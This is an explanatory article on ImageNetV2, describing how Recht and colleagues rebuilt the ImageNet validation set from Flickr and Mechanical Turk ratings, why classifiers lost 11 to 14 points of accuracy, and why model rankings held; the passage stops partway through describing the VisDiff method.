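# ImageNetV2: why image classifiers lost accuracy on a rebuilt test set

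## What was the ImageNet test set, and why rebuild it?

ImageNetV2 is a set of photographs for testing image classifiers, programs that name the kind of object in a picture. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built it by repeating, as closely as they could, the procedure used to create the original ImageNet test set, the most used in the field. The classifiers they tested scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones, but their ranking hardly changed.

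### The 2012 competition data

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million photographs in almost 22,000 classes. Its creators took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. They typed the synonyms into image search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that matched.

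From 2010 the team also ran a yearly competition on parts of the database, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account, more than fifty institutions had taken part by then. The competition had separate tracks for naming objects, locating them and detecting every instance of them, and the naming track drew the most attention. Its 2012 edition, ILSVRC2012, became the standard benchmark, and researchers who report a score "on ImageNet" nearly always mean this subset. It has 1,000 classes, among them African elephant, great white shark, nail and the gymnast's horizontal bar. The counts on ImageNet's download page are these:

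| Part | Images | Labels | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1,281,167 | public | fitting the model |
| Validation set | 50,000 | public | comparing versions of a model |
| Test set | 100,000 | withheld | scoring the finished model |

The organisers withheld the test labels so that nobody could tune a model to them. To get a test score, a team uploaded its model's predictions to an evaluation server, at most twice a week. ImageNet's website still lists the server, with the same limit.

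### How the validation set became the test set

Anyone with the data could score a model on the 50,000 images in the original ImageNet validation set as often as they liked, and most published papers came to report that score. Researchers also used these images to develop new designs and to set hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training begins. They were therefore reporting results on the same images they had used to make their choices.

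Recht and colleagues rebuilt the validation set rather than the official test set because any inflation of scores from years of tuning would be there. They also had practical reasons. The validation labels are public, so they could see what the photographs in each class look like, including classes whose definition is unclear. The photographs also all came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose search tool allows fairly precise queries.

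The validation images also differ from the training images in their source. The usual argument for held-out data assumes that one collection was split at random into training and test sets. But ImageNet was collected over several years, and the organisers refreshed the validation and test images for various editions of the competition. Recht and colleagues, citing a personal communication from Alex Berg, one of the organisers, report that the training images came from several search engines, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, while the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr. ImageNet's page for the 2015 competition, which reused the 2012 data, is less specific. It describes 150,000 photographs from Flickr "and other search engines", of which a random 50,000 became the validation set and the rest the test set. The two accounts are compatible if the other engines contributed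 little.

Recht and colleagues checked whether the difference in source affects scores, using ResNet-50, a widely used neural network. They drew 250,000 images from the training set, divided them at random into five groups of 50,000, and trained the network five times, each time holding out one group and replacing it in the training data with the original validation images. The network's top-5 accuracy (defined below) on the held-out groups ran from 92.55% to 92.62%, against 92.5% on the original validation set, a difference well inside the margin of error. For this network, the mixed sources had no visible effect. Ordinary cross-validation of this kind would also not have revealed the drop on ImageNetV2, where the same network design got 84.7%.

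### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

For each image, a classifier assigns a score to each of the 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose recorded label is the highest-scoring class. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose recorded label is among the five highest-scoring classes. Error is 100% minus accuracy.

Models get five guesses because each ILSVRC image has only one label, though many photographs show more than one object. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. If a model answers "apple", top-1 accuracy counts that as a mistake. The 2012 rules on ImageNet's site let an algorithm name up to five objects so that it would not be penalized for finding one that the labellers had left out.

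Top-1 and top-5 accuracy can differ considerably for the same model. PNASNet, the most accurate network Recht and colleagues tested, reached 82.9% top-1 and about 96% top-5 on the original validation set. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the field's dominant approach, reached 56.5% top-1.

### What a test score estimates

A test set is useful because of what it implies about images outside it. Suppose that labelled images come from some underlying population, or distribution, $\mathcal{D}$. What a researcher wants to know about a model $\hat f$ is its population error $L_{\mathcal{D}}$, the probability that it gets a fresh image from $\mathcal{D}$ wrong. Nobody can compute that directly, so researchers take a test set $S$ of $n$ labelled images and count the number $m$ on which the model's answer differs from the label:

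$$L_S(\hat f) = \frac{m}{n}$$

The test error $L_S$ is simply the fraction of wrong answers.

If the model does not depend on the test set, its test score differs from $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ only through sampling error. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the score, and a 99.99% interval at most about two. With the 50,000 images of the original validation set, the 95% interval extends less than half a point either side.

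Those margins hold only while the model and test set are independent, and reusing the test set breaks that independence. If twenty versions of a model all have a population accuracy of 75%, their scores on 50,000 images will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. If their mistakes are independent, the best score will be about 0.36 points too high, and the researcher will keep that version. (Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect.) The next researcher starts from that version and repeats the process on the same images. The gain at each step is small, but a whole field did this for years. Recht and colleagues use the term adaptive overfitting for the result, in which scores rise because people have fitted their choices to one set of images, without a matching gain on new ones.

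In 2015 the competition had a well-known case of test-set overuse, on the server that was supposed to prevent it. The organisers reported on the ImageNet site (2015) that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had submitted results at least 200 times through at least 30 accounts between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 times in five days in March. They said this helps in two ways. A team can pick the best of many near-identical solutions by its test score, which they thought gave "a small but potentially significant advantage", and it can use the test data to guide its further research. They declared the team's results not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked Baidu to stay away from the server and the competition for twelve months. The team apologised and called it a mistake.

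No rule would have stopped a team from evaluating models on the validation set two hundred times in half a year. By 2019 researchers had been tuning against the same 50,000 images for about seven years, and some papers had used the scores to claim that classifiers now outperformed people. The conventional wisdom in machine learning was that so much reuse must have made the scores unreliable. Recht and colleagues tested this on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes.

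### The three gaps

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of reusing a test set would be to split the original images at random into two test sets, leave one unused, and later compare scores on both. Recht and colleagues write that they know of no such unused set for ImageNet. The 100,000 images behind the evaluation server seem close to one, at least if the validation set was a random third of the same pool, as ImageNet's 2015 description says. But at two submissions a week, testing the more than 60 models in their study would have taken over half a year, and the labels would have stayed hidden, so the team collected new images instead.

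New images bring a complication, because a repeated procedure need not give the same population. Recht and colleagues therefore write $\mathcal{D}'$ for the population behind the new test set $S'$, and split the difference between the old error and the new one into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

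The middle terms cancel, so this identity holds whatever the numbers are. It is written in terms of error, so a drop in accuracy on the new set makes the left side negative.

- The **adaptivity gap** is the amount by which reuse of the old test set makes a model's error there look smaller than its error on the old population.
- The **distribution gap** is the difference that remains between the old and new populations themselves, for instance because the new procedure lets through harder photographs.
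- The **generalization gap** is the luck of the draw in picking 10,000 particular images from the new population.

The last two gaps are easy to confuse. A drop in accuracy caused by hard-to-classify photographs would belong to the generalization gap if the new set contained many of them by chance, but to the distribution gap if the procedure favoured them, so that a second run would favour them again.

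Only the generalization gap has a known size. No existing model had influenced the new images, so the ordinary sampling margins apply, and a margin of one or two points cannot account for a drop of more than ten. The rest must come from adaptivity and distribution, whose effects can't be separated using a single model. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, had a top-1 error of 21.7% on the original validation set and 33.0% on ImageNetV2, 11.3 points higher. The ImageNetV2 result gives $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ to within about a point. But $L_{\mathcal{D}}$, the error on fresh images from the old population, is unknown because nobody had such images. Any value from 21.7% to 33.0% fits the two measurements equally well. If it is 33.0%, the old score was inflated by the full 11.3 points and the new images are no harder than the old, whereas if it is 21.7%, the old score was accurate and the new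 images are harder.

To separate adaptive overfitting from a difference between the two populations of images, Recht and colleagues tested many models, from AlexNet and even older methods up to the best networks of 2018. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same validation images, so they should show more adaptive overfitting than early ones. In the extreme case, the published error would keep falling while the population error stopped improving, and the newest models would do no better than their predecessors on the new images. A plot of new accuracy against old would then flatten towards the top. There is no particular reason for a difference between the populations to produce that pattern, since the new images do not depend on when a model was designed.

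The more accurate models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test set. This is evidence against test-set reuse as the cause of the drop, assuming that overfitting builds up from one generation of models to the next. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison would not reveal a loss from reuse that was roughly equal for every model, and that detecting one would probably require a test set drawn from exactly the same population as the original.

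## How was the new test set collected?

Recht and colleagues had no untouched images from the original population, so they had to imitate the way ImageNet's organisers had collected theirs. They gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and paid crowd workers to rate them. They then sampled 10,000 images from these, ten for each of the 1,000 classes, and looked through every one themselves.

The new set is a fifth the size of the original validation set. A larger one would have narrowed the margin of error, but it might also have been a poorer copy of the original. Flickr has a limited number of good photographs of a given subject from any one year. To find more, the team would have had to accept more doubtful pictures or search a longer period, over which subjects such as cars and mobile phones change.

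### Searching Flickr

Like ImageNet's organisers, Recht and colleagues searched for photographs of each class using its WordNet synonyms, with one query per synonym. They planned to collect up to 100 photographs per class, split evenly among the synonyms, so a class with four synonyms would get up to 25 from each. They expected about one in ten to be good enough, roughly the rate in ImageNet's own collection, which would leave the ten they needed per class.

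Choosing which years to search was harder. Using the same years as ImageNet's organisers would have avoided differences caused by changes over time in what people photograph. But the organisers might already have taken most of the good pictures from those years, leaving harder ones, and this effect would have been difficult to measure. Those years might also contain near copies of ImageNet images, which are hard to detect.

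The team therefore looked for photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012, the day after the final 2012 competition data came out, and 11 July 2013. This period is much shorter than ImageNet's collection period, and they believed the shift over time would be small.

Recht and colleagues sorted Flickr's results by upload date. They avoided sorting by "relevance" or "interestingness" because Flickr may compute those rankings with models trained on ImageNet. Such rankings would put the photographs that those models recognise at the top, which would bias the new test set towards images that are easy for existing classifiers.

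For some classes these queries turned up too few usable pictures. ImageNet's organisers had met the same problem. They had added a word from the parent class to the query if that word also appeared in the class's definition, and they had translated queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Recht and colleagues had a longer list of remedies, and went on to the next one only for classes that still needed images:

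1. Add a word from the parent class, under ImageNet's rule.
2. Raise the limit to 200 images for the class.
3. Extend the dates by a year, to July 2014.
4. Run compound terms together, for example "dialphone" instead of "dial phone".
5. Pick other search words by hand, including translations.

As a result, the images for hard-to-find classes come from a somewhat different search than the rest. The final pool had 208,145 candidates, about twice the 100,000 originally planned.

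### The crowd workers' task

Many of the images Flickr returns for a query are blurry, are paintings, or do not show the object at all. ImageNet's organisers had hired more than 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers from 167 countries to filter out such images. Recht and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk and modelled their task closely on the original.

Each worker saw a grid of 48 images for one class, with the definition of the class and a link to its Wikipedia page. For the class "English foxhound", workers had to pick the images that contained at least one object of that type. They were to include an image even if something partly hid the object or if the scene contained other objects, clutter or text, but to leave out drawings and paintings. The original instructions had the same content in slightly different words. Unlike the original grid, the new one took up more than one screen, so workers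 had to scroll but could see more detail.

The team also mixed at least six images from the original validation set into every grid, in random positions. Three came from the class in question and three from a class close to it in the WordNet hierarchy. To keep workers from spotting the validation images, the team disguised the web addresses of all the images and resized the new photographs to the most common size in the validation set.

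These older images were there partly for quality control, since a worker who ticked everything would also tick the three from the wrong class. More importantly, because the same workers rated old and new images in the same task, Recht and colleagues could put both on one scale. They collected ratings for at least 20 of the 50 validation images in every class.

At least ten workers judged each grid, similar to the number used for ImageNet. If each candidate appeared in only one grid, 208,145 candidates with up to 42 per grid would require nearly 5,000 grids and about 50,000 completed tasks.

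### Selection frequency

From these ticks the team computed a number for each image, its **selection frequency**. For an image $x$ shown in a task for class $c$, it is

$$s(x, c) = \frac{\text{number of workers who selected } x \text{ for class } c}{\text{number of workers who saw } x \text{ in a task for class } c}$$

If eight of ten workers select a photograph as showing an English foxhound, its selection frequency for that class is 0.8. This number measures agreement among workers, so a low value can mean that the photograph does not show a foxhound, that the dog is small or half hidden, or that few workers can tell an English foxhound from an American one.

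The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. ImageNet's organisers had accepted all of these images, but on average about three in ten workers did not select them in 2018.

Scores varied widely between classes. "African elephant" is well known and well defined, and its images mostly scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Images in the class "nail", meaning the fastener, scored much lower because workers often took the word to mean fingernails. Other classes have overlapping definitions, such as "missile" and "projectile, missile", or "Indian elephant" and "tusker", which covers any mammal with prominent tusks.

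### Removing near-duplicates

Sorting by upload date grouped photographs of the same event together, so the "horizontal bar" class had many similar pictures of the same scene from the 2012 Olympics. The original validation set has very few such clusters, and ImageNet's organisers had reported removing near-duplicates, so Recht and colleagues did the same.

They were more concerned about near copies of images already in ImageNet. Networks usually classify their training images correctly, so a near copy of a training image tests memory more than the ability to classify something new. A near copy of a validation image would also undermine the experiment, because models might already be tuned to the original.

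No single measure of similarity catches every near copy, so the team used three:

- **Pixel distance** compares two images point by point. It is cheap to compute, but a small shift or crop can make two nearly identical photographs look far apart.
- **Feature distance** compares the internal activations that the two images produce in VGG, a neural network trained beforehand to classify images. It is less sensitive to small changes in the picture.
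- **Structural similarity** (SSIM) is a standard measure that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. It is expensive, so the team compared each candidate only with the other candidates and with ImageNet images from the five nearest classes in the WordNet hierarchy.

For each candidate, the researchers found the 30 nearest images under each measure, looked at the pairs closer than a set distance, and removed the duplicates. VGG is one of the classifiers they later tested, but here they used its features only to pick out pairs for a person to compare.

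As far as Recht and colleagues know, ImageNet's organisers searched for duplicates using only distance, not structural similarity. A stricter filter could in principle lower scores on the new set if the old one contained many near copies of training images that models get right from memory. The team inspected the original validation set by hand and found very few near-duplicates within it, but that check does not cover copies shared between the validation and training sets.

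### The missing agreement thresholds

ImageNet's organisers accepted an image for a class once enough workers agreed that it belonged there, and the number needed varied by class. Recht and colleagues needed those thresholds to repeat this step exactly, but the ImageNet publications do not give them.

The researchers could not recalculate the original thresholds either. The 2012 doctoral thesis of Jia Deng, one of ImageNet's creators, describes the algorithm that set them, but leaves out details such as how the algorithm grouped images into bins and how many images it used for each class.

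Even the exact thresholds might not have helped much, because the Mechanical Turk workforce had changed between 2010–2012 and 2018. If the new workers were stricter, more careless, or read a definition differently, the same cut-off, such as seven votes out of ten, could let through different photographs.

The team gave up on copying the rule and tried to copy its result. They knew how often their own workers selected the original validation images, so they could look for new images that the same workers selected about as often. Choosing a new sample so that some measured property has the same distribution as in the old one is called **statistic matching**.

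### Matching the ratings class by class

Recht and colleagues matched selection frequencies separately for each class, rather than matching only the average for the whole set. A photograph with a selection frequency of 0.71 would be an unusually doubtful example of an elephant but an unusually clear example of a nail.

For each class, they sorted the rated validation images into five bins by selection frequency: from 0 up to 0.2, 0.2 up to 0.4, 0.4 up to 0.6, 0.6 up to 0.8, and 0.8 to 1.0. An image on a boundary goes into the higher bin. If bin $b$ holds $h_b$ of the class's rated validation images, the target number of new images from that bin is

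$$n_b = 10 \times \frac{h_b}{\sum_{b'} h_{b'}}$$

The team then drew that many candidates at random from the same bin in the new pool. Every candidate in a bin had the same chance of being drawn, so an image that eight of ten workers had selected was as likely to be included as one that all ten had.

Take an invented class with 20 rated validation images and 200 candidates:

| Selection frequency | Rated validation images | Share | Target | Candidates in pool | Images drawn |
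|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 10% | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 20% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 20% | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 24 | 5 |
| **Total** | **20** | **100%** | **10** | **200** | **10** |

The top bin holds only 24 of the 200 candidates, but five of the ten new images come from it because half of the validation images are in that bin. Most of the candidates are in the bottom bin, as one would expect when many search results don't show the object, and none of these is selected.

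The middle bin should supply two images but has only one candidate. When a bin ran short, the rule was to take the missing image from the next higher bin that still had candidates, so the 0.6 to 0.8 bin supplies three images instead of two. More workers agreed on the substitute, so this makes the test set slightly easier. The rule affected 0.8% of the images.

Each class has only 20 rated validation images, so each image counts for 5% of the histogram, or half an image in the target. A few unusual images could therefore shift a class's targets noticeably, though these shifts should largely cancel out over 1,000 classes. The ratings are also noisy because they come from about ten workers per image, and later researchers found that this noise can bias the matching in one direction.

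The finished set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the 0.71 of the original images.

### Three test sets from one pool

Recht and colleagues could not tell how closely their matching followed ImageNet's real selection rule, so they also sampled the pool in two other ways. All three sets have ten images per class.

| Test set | How the ten images for each class were chosen | Average selection frequency |
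|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Sampled to follow the class's histogram of validation ratings | 0.73 |
| Threshold0.7 | Sampled from candidates with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 |
| TopImages | The ten candidates with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 |

In the invented class above, MatchedFrequency includes two images that fewer than 60% of workers ticked. Threshold0.7 would include no such images. TopImages would take all ten of its images from the 24 candidates in the top bin.

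Threshold0.7 is the closest of the three to a fixed agreement rule, although it uses one cut-off for every class, while ImageNet's varied by class. TopImages is the easiest, with pictures that nearly every worker recognised. MatchedFrequency is the main test set because its ratings are closest to those of the original, and the name ImageNetV2 usually refers to it. Classifiers lost about 12 points of accuracy on average on MatchedFrequency and gained about two on TopImages, although all three sets should be at least as easy as the original validation set, judging by their ratings alone.

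Anyone can download the three versions of the test set. Hugging Face's *ImageNetV2* page offers each as a separate archive of about 1.25 gigabytes, and the *imagenet v2* entry in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists them with the same 1,000 labels as the 2012 ImageNet data. A classifier trained on ImageNet can therefore run on any version without retraining, but a score is hard to interpret unless its author names the version.

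### Thirty-three rounds of review

Crowd ratings alone did not guarantee correct labels, least of all among images that few workers had ticked. Recht and colleagues therefore looked at every image in the test sets themselves. Their screen showed the name and definition of a class, the ten images currently chosen for it, and below them ten random validation images from the same class. It sorted the new images by the date they were taken, so that shots of one scene sat side by side. The reviewers rejected an image if it

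- did not represent the class well;
- was a cartoon, painting, drawing or rendering;
- was unclear, blurry, heavily edited or badly obscured, or showed the object only at a small size;
- differed markedly from the original validation images.

After each pass, they drew replacements from the pool, sometimes after a new Flickr search for a particular class, and then reviewed the classes that had changed. It took 33 rounds until no more images needed replacing, though most rounds changed only a few.

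The last criterion required the most judgement. In one round, about half the images for "great white shark" showed models in museums or outdoor statues instead of live sharks in the water. The validation set had fewer such images, so the team replaced some of them with newly sampled shark pictures.

One can argue against that decision because the artificial sharks had come through the same kind of search and crowd task as the other images, so they were arguably part of what repeating the procedure produces. By removing some, the reviewers used their knowledge of the old images to make the new ones more like them, and how many to remove was a matter of taste.

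Recht and colleagues accept that some of these choices are subjective, but doubt that a more hands-off approach would have told them more. They reasoned that a drop in accuracy caused by something easy to spot, such as too many black-and-white photographs, would not have been very interesting. They also cared more about correct labels than about a perfect match with the original test set, because a test set with wrong labels is of little use.

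Reviewers who can see how models perform may unintentionally keep the images that give the result they expect. To guard against this, the team ran no classifiers on the images until the final revision was complete. They saved every earlier revision and later used them to measure the effect of the review.

On MatchedFrequency, the review raised a ResNet's accuracy by about four percentage points, as expected from removing wrong and unclear images. The reviewers' choices therefore did not cause the drop. The first revision, made before anyone had removed images by hand, already showed a large loss of accuracy and the same close relationship between old and new scores.

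## How much accuracy was lost, and did the ranking hold?

Once the images were final, Recht and colleagues ran 67 classifiers on both the original validation set and ImageNetV2, and every one scored lower on ImageNetV2. The most accurate network lost 10.7 points of top-1 accuracy, but the order of the models barely changed.

Of the 67 models, 64 are convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters across an image and have dominated the field since AlexNet. The team took the models from public code libraries, already trained where possible. A few designs appear two or three times because more than one library offered a trained copy.

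The other three are Fisher vector models, the leading approach before neural networks took over. They summarise hand-designed measurements of local edges and colours and pass the summary to a simple classifier. Recht and colleagues found no public code that reached the published accuracy, so they wrote their own version, whose top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the 2012 competition result. They used it as a baseline to see whether a very different kind of model would follow the same trend.

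### The size of the drop

The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for eight of the models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The second column gives each model's rank among the 67, first on the old images and then on the new ones.

| Model | Rank | Original validation set | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 1 → 3 | 82.9 [82.5, 83.2] | 72.2 [71.3, 73.1] | 10.7 |
| NASNet | 4 → 1 | 82.5 [82.2, 82.8] | 72.2 [71.3, 73.1] | 10.3 |
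| ResNet-152 | 21 → 21 | 78.3 [77.9, 78.7] | 67.0 [66.1, 67.9] | 11.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 37 → 39 | 76.1 [75.8, 76.5] | 63.3 [62.4, 64.3] | 12.8 |
| VGG-19 (with batch normalisation) | 43 → 44 | 74.2 [73.8, 74.6] | 61.9 [60.9, 62.8] | 12.3 |
| MobileNet | 54 → 56 | 71.0 [70.6, 71.4] | 57.4 [56.4, 58.4] | 13.6 |
| AlexNet | 64 → 64 | 56.5 [56.1, 57.0] | 44.0 [43.0, 45.0] | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (largest version) | 65 → 65 | 35.1 [34.7, 35.5] | 24.1 [23.2, 24.9] | 11.0 |

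VGG-19, a 2014 model, scored 72.4% on the old images without batch normalisation (a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training). PNASNet, from 2018, scored almost exactly the same on the new images.

Among the convolutional networks, NASNet lost the least accuracy, at 10.3 points, and MobileNet, a small network meant for phones, lost the most, at 13.6. The better networks lost slightly fewer points, but their error rates rose by a larger proportion. PNASNet's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, an increase of more than 60%, while AlexNet's rose from 43.5% to 56.0%, or less than 30%.

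Top-5 accuracy also fell, with PNASNet, a 2018 network, dropping from 96.2% to 90.1%. Recht and colleagues compare this with the winners of the ImageNet competition, who reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014. By that measure, the drop is equivalent to about five years of progress. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because a 2013 network would score much lower than 89% on the new images. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, for example, fell from 79.1% to 67.4%.

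Across all the models, the average loss was 11.8 points in top-1 accuracy and 8.2 points in top-5 accuracy. Allowing five guesses reduces the loss by only about a third, because for many of the extra mistakes the recorded label is not among the model's first five answers.

### The ranking

When the models are ranked by top-1 accuracy, 32 of the 67 hold the same place on both test sets, and 59 move by no more than two places. The BN-Inception network moves the most, rising five places from 48th to 43rd.

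Models changed rank where their scores were nearly tied. The networks ranked 43rd to 50th on the original validation set are within a point of each other, and each of their scores on ImageNetV2 has a margin of error of about one point either way. The top models were also nearly tied. NASNet replaced PNASNet in first place, but the top four scores on ImageNetV2 are all 72.1% or 72.2%. The choice of code library can matter as much. Two trained copies of plain VGG-19, from different libraries, are 1.4 points and four places apart on the original validation set.

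The ranking is a little less stable for top-5 accuracy, where the scores are closer together. ResNet-152 moves the most, from 22nd to 14th.

The larger differences between models all remained on the new test set. PNASNet beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones, so the progress researchers had reported over those six years carried over to photographs they had never used. In 2018, the old scores were a reliable way to choose between two networks unless the two were nearly tied, but they overstated accuracy on newly collected photographs by more than ten points.

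*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on why benchmarks have worked, extends this to the whole field, concluding that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. One of its examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. Researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues instead tested already trained models on new images, so the two results are different findings that support each other.

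### A straight line from old scores to new

If each convolutional network is a point on a graph, with its old accuracy on the horizontal axis and its new accuracy on the vertical one, the points lie close to a straight line. In percent, the line is

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

For ResNet-152, the linear fit gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. For PNASNet, it gives 71.8%, and the measured accuracy was 72.2%. AlexNet, whose accuracy is further from that of most of the networks, scored 1.5 points above its predicted 42.5%.

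Recht and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, resampling the data 100,000 times and fitting a new line each time. The 95% interval is 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope and −26.0 to −17.8 for the offset. A steeper line through the same points has a lower offset, so the line's predictions vary less than they would if the slope and offset were independent. Pairing the steepest slope with the lowest offset gives ResNet-152 a prediction of 67.2, and pairing the shallowest slope with the highest offset gives 66.0.

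Because the slope is above 1, each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. On this line, a network with 60% accuracy on the original validation set loses 13.6 points, and one with 80% loses 11.4. The whole interval for the slope is above 1, whereas overfitting that grew with each generation of models would produce a slope below 1.

The formula works only in the accuracy range of the convolutional networks. It predicts 18.8% for the largest Fisher vector model, which scored 24.1%, and 3.3% for the smallest, which scored 15.0%. Recht and colleagues left these models out of their main plots because including them would have squeezed the convolutional networks into one corner. They got a better fit for all 67 models by plotting accuracy on the probit scale, which stretches values near 0 and 100%. On that scale, one line fits both families of model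 over a range of about 60 percentage points.

### Chance, cross-validation and the manual review

Bad luck in drawing the 10,000 images is unlikely to explain a drop this large. ResNet-152 lost 11.3 points, more than twenty times the standard error of the difference between its two scores. The agreement among 67 models adds little evidence against bad luck, because they were all tested on the same images and an unlucky draw would have lowered all their scores.

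The cross-validation described in the first section is evidence against the idea that networks do worse on any images outside the original validation set. The five retrained ResNet-50 networks scored about 92.6% top-5 on held-out training images, against 84.7% on ImageNetV2, so the loss appears only with images that the new team collected.

This result also counts against the idea that networks had adapted to the particular 50,000 validation images, though not decisively. Recht and colleagues note that researchers may have adaptively overfit to the training images too, because they often tune their settings for fast training and high training accuracy. The experiment also tested only one network design.

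The manual review raised accuracy, so it did not cause the drop either. A straight line fitted the scores on the first, unreviewed revision about as well as those on the finished set, so the review did not create the linear pattern.

### Three test sets, fourteen points apart

The most informative experiment used the other two versions of ImageNetV2, Threshold0.7 and TopImages, which come from the same pool as MatchedFrequency. The table gives average selection frequency, the average change in accuracy from the original validation set, and top-1 accuracy for four models.

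| | Original validation set | MatchedFrequency | Threshold0.7 | TopImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average selection frequency | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Average top-1 change (points) | | −11.8 | −3.2 | +2.1 |
| Average top-5 change (points) | | −8.2 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 75.3 | 80.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 58.2 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 29.1 | 34.2 |

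Every convolutional network scored higher on TopImages than on the original validation set, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Changing the rule for picking photographs from MatchedFrequency to TopImages raised average top-1 accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between VGG-11, at 69.0%, and PNASNet, the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study if AlexNet and the similarly weak SqueezeNet are left out.

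The ranking also held on Threshold0.7 and TopImages, where the largest top-1 moves were five and seven places, and straight lines again fitted the scores well. For top-5 accuracy on TopImages, however, the slope was only 0.88, with an interval of 0.81 to 0.91, so better networks gained less. Recht and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected overfitting or the networks approaching 100%, where there is little left to gain.

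The 14-point swing matters for the split into three gaps. The adaptivity gap, $L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}$, depends only on the old test set and the old population, so for any given model it is the same whichever new set is used for comparison. Write $S'_M$ and $S'_T$ for MatchedFrequency and TopImages, and $\mathcal{D}'_M$ and $\mathcal{D}'_T$ for the populations behind them. Subtracting one comparison from the other cancels the adaptivity gap:

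$$L_{S'_M} - L_{S'_T} = \left(L_{\mathcal{D}'_M} - L_{\mathcal{D}'_T}\right) + \text{sampling error}$$

ResNet-152's error rate rose from 19.7% on the original test set to 33.0% on the new one, an increase of 13.3 points. Sampling error accounts for little more than one point, and nobody had tuned a model on either set, so the rest must come from a difference between the two populations of images. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, because the researchers had inspected both sets and removed incorrect images.

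Differences in how people select images can therefore produce a drop as large as the one on MatchedFrequency, even when the image source and the workers stay the same. So Recht and colleagues call the distribution gap their leading hypothesis. They suspect it comes from small variations in the human labelling, such as who the workers are, how much they earn, how the task looks on screen and how workers interpret a vague class definition.

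The experiment shows that this cause is big enough to produce the whole drop, but not that it did. If reuse of the old test set had inflated every old score by five points, TopImages would be about seven points easier than the old population and MatchedFrequency about seven points harder, and every figure in the table would be the same. The evidence from the slope and from cross-validation makes this explanation less plausible.

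### What makes the images hard

Networks were less accurate on images with lower selection frequencies. On MatchedFrequency, average accuracy on images that 40% to 60% of workers had ticked was about 20 points below the figure for the whole set and about 30 points below the figure for the original validation set. Within the original set, the gap was smaller, with accuracy on images in that band about 10 to 15 points below the full-set average. Recht and colleagues conclude that they could have built an even harder test set from correctly labelled Flickr photographs while keeping the average selection frequency in each class above 50%.

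But selection frequency, at least as the team measured it, cannot fully explain the drop. MatchedFrequency has a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original validation set (0.73 against 0.71), so by that measure it should be no harder. When Recht and colleagues compared old and new images within the same band of selection frequency, the networks still did worse on the new ones, by about 20 points in the middle bands and 5 to 10 points in the lowest and highest.

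Interpolating between Threshold0.7 and TopImages suggests that a new test set would need an average selection frequency of roughly 0.90 to be as easy for the networks as the old images, which averaged 0.71. Either the new photographs are harder in some way that crowd workers do not notice, or the ratings make them look clearer than they are. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) argues that the ratings are part of the problem, because noise in them skews the matching.

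Knowing an image's exact selection frequency would not explain why it is hard to classify. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, filters such as sepia or black and white, and unusual poses as possible reasons, but do not settle the question. They would have liked a short description of how the two test sets differ, partly because it might let researchers close some of the accuracy gap by training on altered or additional images.

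Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, tried to produce such descriptions automatically. Their program, VisDiff, works in two stages:

1. It draws 20 random images from each of two collections, writes a caption for every one, and has the language model GPT-4 propose differences between the two groups of captions. It repeats this with several samples.
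2. It scores every image in both collections against each proposed difference, using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture. It then ranks the proposals by how well they separate the collections and drops those that are not statistically significant.

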